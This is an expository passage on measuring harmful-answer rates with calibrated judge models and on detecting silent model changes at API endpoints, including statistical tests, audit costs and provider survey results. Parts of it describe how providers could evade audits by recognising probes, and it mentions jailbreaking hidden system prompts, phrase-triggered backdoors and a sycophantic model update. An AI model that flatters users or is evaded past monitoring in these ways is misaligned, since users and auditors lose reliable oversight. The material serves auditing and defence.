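The calibration gives two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful. Specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. "Truly" here means according to the human labels. If θ is the true harmful-answer rate, the judge will on average mark a share p of the answers as harmful:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

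The first part is the harmful answers the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose people have labelled 200 harmful answers, of which the judge caught 180, and 1,000 harmless ones, of which it cleared 995. Its sensitivity is then 0.90 and its specificity 0.995. For the 12 in 1,000, the correction gives

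θ = (0.012 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.007 / 0.895 = 0.0078, or 0.78%

About 7 of the 12 flagged answers were probably harmful and 5 were false alarms, and the judge missed about one harmful answer. A judge that correctly classifies 99.5% of harmless answers still inflates the measured rate of harmful answers by half, because nearly all the answers are harmless.

For the uncertainty, Lee and colleagues add up three variances. They come from the limited number of test answers (n), of labelled harmless answers (m₀) and of labelled harmful answers (m₁):

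u² = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

| Source of uncertainty | Term inside the brackets | Contribution to u |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test answers | 0.012 × 0.988 / 1,000 = 0.00001186 | 0.38 percentage points |
| Specificity, from 1,000 labelled harmless answers | 0.992² × 0.995 × 0.005 / 1,000 = 0.00000490 | 0.25 points |
| Sensitivity, from 200 labelled harmful answers | 0.0078² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 200 = 0.00000003 | 0.02 points |
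| All three combined | 0.00001678 | 0.46 points |

The standard uncertainty of 0.46 percentage points is more than half the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which includes an adjustment for small samples, runs from zero to about 1.9%. To reflect this uncertainty, the published figure should read "0.78%, and probably below 2%".

The budget also shows where more work would help. Sending 10,000 requests instead of 1,000 would reduce u to 0.28 points, but no number of requests could reduce it below 0.25 without more labelled answers. Nearly all of that remaining 0.25 comes from uncertainty in the specificity. JCGM says that the effort spent on each input should be in proportion to its effect on the result, which here means labelling many more harmless answers before labelling another harmful one.

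A judge model may not be worth using here. If people labeled all 1,000 test answers without mistakes, the standard uncertainty would be only 0.28 points, and this would take fewer labels than the 1,200 used for the judge's figures. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a calibrated judge has the best chance of beating human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. For rare harms, a judge saves work only if the evaluator reuses the calibration for many tests.

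Sharing a calibration assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every system. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption among its limitations. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption using the denominator of the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On a set of biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, sharing the calibration led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

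Fiedler's questions tested knowledge, but safety evaluators have a particular reason to worry because harmful answers can be rare. A system that gives harmful answers to 0.78% of requests would have to answer about 25,600 requests to produce 200 harmful answers for people to label. The evaluator will be tempted to take them instead from a model that produces them more often, whose harmful answers may be cruder and easier to recognise. If the judge detects only 60% of the tested system's harmful answers, rather than 90%, the corrected rate is 1.18%.

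The specificity of 0.995 is also generous. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, compared a safety judge with human raters on 500 answers. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, often because the topic sounded dangerous. Its specificity was 0.86. At that rate, it would flag about 137 answers in the 1,000-request test even if none were harmful.

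### An unrecorded change of judge

The judge is usually a hosted model too, so it has the same problem with names as the system under test. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the judge in January through an alias, and the provider points the alias to a new version in February. In March the judge flags 12 of 1,000 answers, and the evaluator corrects the count with January's figures. The correct answer depends on the new version's specificity, which nobody has measured:

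| Specificity of the March judge | Rate implied by 12 flags in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.988 | 0% |
| 0.990 | 0.22% |
| 0.995 (the January figure) | 0.78% |
| 0.999 | 1.22% |

At 0.988, false alarms alone would account for about all 12 flags. The evaluator would report 0.78% with an uncertainty of 0.46 points in every row, because the uncertainty budget has no entry for a change the evaluator doesn't know about.

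An evaluator who suspects that the judge has changed could add a Type B entry. If the new specificity might be up to 0.004 higher or lower than the old one, with every value in between equally likely, the extra contribution is about 0.26 points and the total rises to 0.52. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but the range of 0.004 is a guess, and the chain of calibrations remains broken at the judge until somebody runs the new version on the labelled answers.

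Researchers have measured such changes outside safety testing, and the changes can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that graded essays. All five changed how severely the model graded, and four also changed its agreement with human graders, but the changes had no consistent direction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of increasing size and successive releases of a commercial model. Only one step to a larger or newer judge clearly improved accuracy.

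*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. It classifies the changes by the remedy each one needs. If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, recalibration is enough. If it ranks the proposals differently, no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so everything has to be scored again. If it can no longer tell proposals apart, it should not be used. This happened with an update of Mistral-Small, which gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each.

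A safety judge that failed in this last way would have a J close to zero. Because the correction divides by J, small calibration errors would then become huge errors in the rate. Zhang and Yang found that an audit of about 200 calls on items with known properties was enough to distinguish the three cases. Their Mistral judge still worked on computer code after the update, so such an audit has to use material similar to that in the real test.

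The baker's second weight also has a counterpart for tests that run continuously. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) sets aside a fixed group of answers with human labels and has the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. A change in the tested product cannot affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels changes, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt instead, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

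For comparison, Li also repeated an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrived. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition of a test with a 5% false alarm rate is another chance for a false alarm. Li's method accumulates evidence in a way that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a limit, however often someone checks.

### Drift of the tested system

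The 0.46 points apply to the configuration that answered on the day of the test. Most readers want to know about the service in the months afterwards, and for that claim the budget needs another term:

u²(later) = u²(test) + u²(drift)

Laboratories make this kind of allowance for their own standards. If a brass weight has been calibrated every year for ten years, its record shows roughly how much its mass changes between calibrations.

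An evaluator can estimate the drift term in the same way from repeated tests. In the earlier example of a weekly test with an average of 12 flagged answers, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.4. If the weekly counts over half a year have a standard deviation of 5, the part that chance does not explain is √(5² − 3.4²), or about 3.6 answers. Dividing by 0.895 gives 0.41 percentage points, which raises the total uncertainty from 0.46 to 0.61. The calculation assumes that the judge and the requests stayed the same, because any change in them would count as system drift.

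The estimate is reasonable for routine variation, such as traffic moving between machines, but much less useful for the changes that matter most. A brass weight wears slowly, and next year's wear will probably resemble last year's. A provider's decisions to install new model weights or loosen a filter don't follow such a pattern. Weekly tests of GPT-4o might have shown almost no drift right up to the sycophantic update of April 2025. If the provider announces its changes, the evaluator can leave them out of the drift term and treat each as the start of a new measurand. Otherwise, the evaluator can't use past data to put an upper bound on the next change.

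Measurement uncertainty is doubt about the value of a defined measurand. If the provider replaces a filter after the test, the old result remains as accurate as before, but it describes a different system from the one now in service. It therefore seems better to report 0.78% with an uncertainty of 0.46 percentage points for the tested configuration, and to state any allowance for drift separately, with the period it covers and the assumption behind it. A single widened interval would suggest that the evaluator had measured something about the future.

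### These requests, or all requests like them

The largest entry in the budget, the 0.38 points from 1,000 test answers, depends on which kind of accuracy is being measured, and evaluators often don't state this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

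The same distinction applies to harmful answers. If the claim is about all requests of this kind, the 1,000 are a sample, and the entry of 0.38 points is correct. If the claim is about only these 1,000 requests, the only uncertainty in this entry comes from variation between repeated runs. In that case, if the same 12 requests produce the flagged answers every time, the entry is zero and the total falls from 0.46 to 0.25 points. If every request is equally likely to produce a flagged answer, the entry stays at 0.38.

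NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, shows that the choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. In an evaluation of 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model had done better on the benchmark's questions, but the evidence did not show that it would do better on similar ones. Keller and colleagues recommend a type of statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

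For safety tests, the hardest assumption to justify is that the 1,000 requests are a fair sample of some population. Somebody wrote or selected them. Attackers choose requests they expect to work and change the ones that fail. A generalized rate is meaningful for "requests like those on this list", but extending it to what attackers will send requires judgement rather than statistics.

### Objections to measuring safety in this way

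Concepts from metrology apply less directly to a safety test than to an AI system used as a measuring instrument. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) holds that measurand, uncertainty and traceability apply directly to AI systems in medicine, but the system it proposes is the instrument, since it estimates the state of a patient. In a safety test, the AI system is the object being measured, and the property of interest is less well defined than mass.

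Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists four difficulties in measuring AI systems: attributes such as fairness and alignment are ill-defined and overlap; the systems change over time; evaluators have to infer most of what interests them from indirect signs, as psychologists do with intelligence; and behaviour depends heavily on context. Perrier concludes that the field needs its own measurement theory, built from metrology, psychometrics and the mathematics of scales. The mathematics of scales sets out when numbers can properly represent a property. For numbers to represent safety, for example, the relation "at least as safe as" has to put systems in a consistent order. There may be no such order for safety as a whole, because one system can be better at refusing weapons requests and another at handling questions about suicide. Systems can still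 be ordered on a single rate measured under a single rubric, because the order is that of the numbers.

Safety test results could therefore be traceable even without an agreed unit of safety. A rate is a pure number, and JCGM's notes allow the reference to be a measurement procedure. Evaluators could make their results traceable to a procedure such as "version 2 of this rubric, applied by three trained raters who decide by majority". Such results are comparable only with others that use the same procedure, so rates of 0.8% under one rubric and 1.2% under another do not show which system is safer.

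Disagreement about what counts as harmful is a more serious obstacle, though traceability requires only a stated reference, not one that everybody accepts. People who reject a rubric can still find out exactly what a result under it means and ask for separate results by category. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes "measurement trees", in which an overall figure summarises several narrower ones and the reader can see how each level is built from the one below.

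But a rubric that trained raters apply differently is a poor reference even for people who accept it, and when harms are rare, small disagreements can change the result considerably. The judge's specificity of 0.995 rests on five answers that people labelled harmless and the judge flagged. If a second panel decided that the judge had been right about three of them, the corrected rate would rise from 0.78% to 1.11%. Lee and colleagues' formula treats the human labels as the truth, so it has no term for disagreement between raters. An evaluator could estimate one by having two panels label the same answers independently.

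Human standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looks for rising expectations among people who compare language models' answers. It follows 1.26 million comparisons between models with fixed versions, excluding aliases that could point to something new. These were judgements of quality, but there is no obvious reason why judgements of harm could not shift too. The date of the labels is therefore part of the reference, like the date on the brass weight's certificate.

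This use of fixed models suggests an answer to another objection, that AI has nothing as stable as a brass weight. NIST sells reference materials, which are uniform and stable substances that laboratories use to check their methods. A frozen open-weight model could serve the same purpose for safety tests. Anyone can use the file's hash to confirm that they have the same model, and the file does not wear as metal does. Several laboratories could establish the model's harmful-answer rate under a given rubric and publish the value with its uncertainty. If evaluators then ran the model through their own test and got 4% when the certified value was 3% ± 0.3, they would know that something in their test was different before they used the test on other systems.

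The certificate would have to specify the serving software and settings as well as the weights, because the same weights can behave differently on different hosts. It would also need an expiry date. A judge may make different errors on the blunt answers of an old open-weight model than on the answers of a new commercial one, and the same problem arises when models share a calibration. So a reference model can show that a test has changed but cannot replace labelled answers from systems like the one under test.

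*AILuminate* grades systems against reference models, but the reference can change. Ghosh and colleagues take the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and use the worse of their two scores as the reference. A system whose rate is between half and one and a half times the reference is graded "Good", and one at three times the reference or more is graded "Poor". A system with a rate of 1.2% would be "Good" against a reference of 1.0%, but if small open models improved until the reference was 0.4%, the same system with the same answers would be "Poor". MLCommons intends this so that expectations rise as the technology improves, but a grade without the date and version of its reference cannot be compared with an older one.

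Ghosh and colleagues consider the evaluator's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and expect much of the bias to cancel because it affects the reference too. With the judge in the worked example, only part of it would cancel. Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of a system's answers and 2.4% of the reference's. The ratio of the raw rates is 0.50, but the corrected rates are 0.78% and 2.12%, and their ratio is 0.37. False alarms add about the same amount to both rates, so subtracting one rate from the other removes them, but dividing does not. The raw difference of 1.2 points is 0.895 times the corrected difference of 1.34, provided the judge makes the same errors on both systems.

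## Detecting a changed model from outside the provider

A reader who wants to rely on the corrected rate of 0.78% months later must check whether the tested configuration is still deployed, usually without help from the provider. Outsiders can send requests and compare the answers with earlier ones or, if the weights are public, with answers from a copy they run themselves.

An unchanged model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a test has to compare distributions of answers rather than single answers. An endpoint is the address at which one provider serves one model. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the endpoint does. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same for every prompt in the test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this formulation. If P comes from the same endpoint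 at an earlier date, the test checks for change over time. If P comes from published weights, it checks whether a host runs the model it advertises.

### False alarms, power and the permutation test

Any such test can report a difference where there is none (a false alarm) or miss a real one. Testers fix the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. The power of a test is the probability that it reports a real difference, and it rises with the size of the difference and the number of samples.

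Suppose an endpoint returns the probability that its reply to a fixed prompt begins with "Hello". An evaluator takes four readings in March (60%, 61%, 62% and 64%) and four in April (63%, 65%, 66% and 67%). Rounding and other people's traffic make the readings vary even if nothing has changed, so the question is whether the rise is larger than such variation would produce. A permutation test answers it as follows:

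1. The averages are 61.75% and 65.25%, so the difference is 3.5 percentage points.
2. If nothing changed, the labels "March" and "April" are arbitrary, and any four of the eight readings could equally well have come in March. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight.
3. For each of the 70 choices, the evaluator works out the difference between the two averages.
4. Four of the choices give a difference of at least 3.5 points in either direction. They are the real grouping, the grouping of 60 to 63 against 64 to 67, and the mirror image of each.
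5. The p-value is the share of choices with a difference this large: 4/70, or 5.7%.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the evaluator cannot report a change. Even if every April reading had been above every March one, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 2.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test with four readings on each side therefore cannot detect a change, however large. Ten readings on each side allow 184,756 groupings, and software usually tries a random selection of them.

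The 5.7% doesn't show that the endpoint stayed the same, either. That requires an equivalence test, in which the tester chooses a difference small enough to ignore and then checks whether the data are strong enough to conclude that the real difference is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) constructs such tests from the same kind of distance that Gao and colleagues use. An auditor who must confirm that a certified system is still in place needs an equivalence test, but the methods described below all test for a difference.

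Continuous monitoring also needs a much lower false-alarm rate than 5%. At that rate, hourly tests of a single unchanged endpoint would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

### Comparing whole answers

Many endpoints return only text. Two samples of 50-token answers may not have a single answer in common even if they come from the same model, so counting exact matches would be hopeless with small samples. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by the share of positions at which they have the same token. They then compare the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. The result is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

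MMD = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 s(P, Q)

Here s is the average similarity between two answers, one drawn from each of the distributions in brackets. For example, two March answers might agree at 40% of positions on average, two April answers also at 40%, and a March and an April answer at 34%. The MMD would then be 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.12. For identical distributions it would be zero, apart from sampling error. A permutation test can then convert the MMD into a p-value.

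In simulations, the researchers had open-weight models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text ten times each. The test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had quantized (stored at lower numerical precision) or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their word choice). It had much less power against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Fine-tuning was easier to detect, and even brief training on computer code detectably changed a model's continuations of Wikipedia text.

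In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful and still flagged 11 endpoints. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed optimizations likely to alter the output, in its case quantization. Unless that disclosure concerned other endpoints, the test missed a change that the company had openly announced. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper says that the company did not know of the results before publication.)

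The test needs several answers to each prompt, so a provider might notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends each prompt only once and uses prompts from real conversations. The auditor must have the model's weights, because the method compares each answer from the endpoint with 100 answers from a local copy.

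The local copy also supplies the score for the comparison. At each position in an answer, it ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that actually appears, so an answer made up of the model's favourite tokens scores low. The auditor then notes what share of the 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

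ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest share. With four prompts, the evenly spread shares 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the lowest possible value, 0.02. Shares of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give a much higher value, 0.61, because the endpoint's answers are consistently odder than the local ones.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send some requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power (its chance of detecting the alteration) over every share of altered requests from none to all. With 100 prompts, the average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden system prompts that jailbreak the model, which are among the changes a safety evaluator would most like to catch. It was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions of two of them, Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.05, no better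 than the false-alarm rate. An audit needs only 100 paid requests, but the auditor also has to generate 10,000 answers from a local copy of the model, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run the test on their closed models.

### Watching a single token

Some endpoints return log-probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely next tokens, typically the top 5 to 20. They give far more information about the model than a sampled word, which is a single draw from its distribution. Chauvin and colleagues base their monitoring on log-probabilities, so they need only the first token of a reply to "x".

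Their statistic is the average change in log-probability:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ | āᵢ − b̄ᵢ |

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two samples, and n is the number of tokens that appear in either. If a reply doesn't list a token, the token gets the lowest log-probability in that reply. For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 in the earlier sample and −0.6, −1.4 and −2.9 in the later one, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or 0.1. A permutation test then shows whether ordinary variation could explain this difference.

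To compare methods on small changes, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, deleted 0.1% to 100% of the weights in others, and added random noise of various strengths to the rest. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher score when comparing the original with a changed model than when comparing two samples of the original. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

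| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of requests an hour. The test compares ten rounds with ten others, so an evaluator on this budget would need about ten hours after a change to collect a full new sample. The low score for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its 77.4% power in the earlier simulations, since many TinyChange alterations are much smaller than quantization.

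Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a LoRA step. The method can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter when demand is high.

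Access is the main obstacle. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned log-probabilities. Access can also get worse, as it did on September 24, 2025, when OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This makes one-token monitoring through OpenRouter more expensive.

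*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that needs only the model's text output. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, the model sometimes starts its reply to such a prompt with one of these tokens and sometimes with another. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens no longer appears at the start of replies.

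A token can also disappear by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all begin with the same one 25% of the time, so a monitor that checked one prompt three times would raise frequent false alarms. The researchers therefore average over five prompts. On an extended version of TinyChange, their method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. They found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On two others the method could not work, because the model reasons before answering and the host hides the reasoning, including its first token.

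### Changes found at ten providers

The hourly monitoring that found no changes at OpenAI gave very different results at other providers. "Observation" in the table is Chauvin and colleagues' total monitoring time across each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Observation (years) | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
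| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

The average endpoint thus changed slightly less than once a year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect fewer changes because the official weights are fixed and public. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower. The rates for the smaller providers rest on very little data, and the zero for DeepSeek, based on about a month of monitoring one endpoint, is almost no evidence of stability.

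The researchers had no list of actual changes to check against, so they set a strict threshold for reporting one. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This should exclude nearly all random fluctuations, but it also excludes many real changes. A rollout spread over a week could go undetected because each day's replies would be much like those from the day before.

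The border-input method found changes at a higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues used it to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026 and identified 8 lasting changes, equivalent to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The endpoints and the alarm rule were different, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers now change their models more often. Together AI's public changelog provides rare confirmation of a detected change. It shows that on January 29 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size.

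### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

An endpoint may differ from an auditor's local copy of the model for legitimate reasons. Hosts set their own default temperatures and repetition penalties, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) therefore tests the broader null hypothesis that the endpoint runs the advertised model in any one of a range of legitimate configurations. It looks for providers that send a small share of requests to a cheaper model.

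Their method requires the weights of the advertised model but only text from the endpoint. It rests on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is high for unlikely tokens. For each answer, the auditor calculates

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √( Σₜ σₜ² )

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t under the advertised model, Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that position, and σₜ² is the surprisal's variance. A z of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own answers usually are.

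A host that raises the temperature makes all its answers slightly more surprising, while one that substitutes another model for 10% of requests produces a few very surprising answers. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the z scores of all the answers are centred on zero, which removes most of the shift that affects all of them. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the auditor generates answers locally in 16 to 19 honest configurations, finds the count that only 5% of honest audits exceed for each configuration, and uses the largest. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 in 200.

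Mei and colleagues' method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 ordinary commercial endpoints. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. They also adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to the same range of honest configurations, but neither ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. Those tests are most useful to an auditor who knows exactly how an honest host would run the model.

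The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on the developer's own platform and gave long answers, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even if it handled a quarter of 400 requests. The method also failed to detect endpoints with 4-bit weights when the answers were short.

The result of an audit depends on which configurations the auditor counts as honest. When the researchers left repetition penalties off their list, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. The list also includes different temperatures and a default system prompt. A safety evaluator might want to shorten it, because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that a system prompt can shift how readily a model refuses. An endpoint could therefore pass as honest while its refusal rate differs from the one in the published evaluation.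 One host adds its own system prompt, and the test still flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

### Providers that try to hide a change

An intermittent substitution is harder to find than a complete one for a simple mathematical reason. If a provider sends a share q of requests to another model A, the distribution of answers becomes

Q = (1 − q)P + qA, so that Q − P = q(A − P)

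The difference is proportional to q, and the MMD, a squared distance, is proportional to q². At 10% substitution, the MMD is one hundredth of what it would be if the provider had replaced the model completely.

According to Zhu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that a provider can escape detection by quantizing the model, substituting another model for randomly chosen requests, or evading benchmarks. Ristea and Mavroudis report that Cai and colleagues concluded software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions. The results for border inputs and API-TAIL weaken that conclusion for small changes and partial substitution, but it still holds for a provider that knows the test. For example, a monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour makes 8,760 identical requests a year, which a provider could easily recognise and answer with the old model. Natural prompts are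 harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that fully understands it.

Chauvin and colleagues point out that treating monitoring requests differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught doing so would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is reasonable for large companies with much to lose, but less reassuring for an obscure host that competes on price.

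To make evasion harder, Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting the prompts used for checking, called probes, into two sets. Evaluators publish one set so that anyone can repeat the check. They keep the other set secret and replace its prompts over time. If the private probes show a change but the public ones don't, the provider may have tuned a new configuration to give the old answers to the public probes. Requests from both sets also have to come from varied accounts, places and network addresses, or the provider could identify the evaluator without recognizing the prompts.

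Private probes are awkward to use on closed models because a prompt is useful only if someone has recorded the old configuration's answer to it. An evaluator would have to send a large stock of secret prompts on the day of the safety test, then resend them a few at a time in later checks. By then the provider would already have the prompts in its logs, though mixed with other users' traffic. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can generate the reference answers locally, so the host doesn't receive a prompt until it is used in a check.

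Even private probes can't prove that nothing has changed. They make deception harder and more likely to be noticed. A stronger guarantee requires evidence from inside the provider, such as hardware attestation.

### Changed outputs, changed models and changed safety

A positive test shows that the distribution of outputs changed, at least for the prompts in the test, but not that the provider changed the model or that the model became less safe. The cases below show how one of these changes can occur without the others.

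| What happened | Did outputs change? | Did the weights change? | Did safety change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host dropped the space at the start of each answer | Yes | No | No |
| A researcher fine-tuned a model for one step | Yes, very slightly | Yes | Probably not noticeably |
| Together AI redirected a name to a different model | Yes | Yes | Unknown without a safety test |
| A provider loosened a filter on biology questions | Only for some biology questions | No | Yes |

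The missing space comes from a real case, in which Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model in every trial. The test compares answers position by position, so one missing character shifted everything after it. Restoring the space cut the share of flagged trials to 21%. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected at Chutes may have been just as superficial. The tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which suggests a change to the software that turns the model's output into text.

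The size of a difference also doesn't show how much it matters. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference. Some pairs had a large MMD because they gave different wrong answers.

Missing a dangerous change is worse than raising an alarm over a harmless one. When Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it did not have to change the weights, so a test that compares the first token of the reply to "x", or the continuation of a Wikipedia article about a bank, would presumably have missed the change. Randomly sampling ordinary requests is not much better. If a change affects one request in 10,000, a test with 250 random prompts has a 2.5% chance of including an affected one.

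Changes to the weights are harder to confine to one kind of prompt. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code, its Wikipedia continuations changed too. A backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a rare phrase sets off) trained into the weights might leave similar traces in ordinary answers. The one-token methods would then be useful against some dangers that they do not test directly. However, TinyChange contains no backdoored models, so its results do not show how often this would work. A rule in the filter stack that switches off protection for the same phrase would leave no trace in other answers.

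To find out whether safety changed, an evaluator has to test the relevant behaviour. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for changes in a chosen behaviour, such as how toxic a model's answers are. The tester sets how much change to tolerate, so harmless variation need not raise an alarm. The test evaluates evidence as it accumulates and controls the false-alarm rate, and it detected changes with hundreds of prompts. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the choice of tool, counting two observations as similar only if the same type of prompt led to the same choice.

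Tests of this kind detect changes only in the behaviour they measure. A shift test limited to toxicity might have missed the sycophancy of GPT-4o's April 2025 update, as OpenAI's own deployment tests did. A one-token monitor with access to the version in ChatGPT could well have flagged the new weights within a day, but it would not have shown that the model had begun to flatter people.

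## Proving from inside the provider which configuration ran

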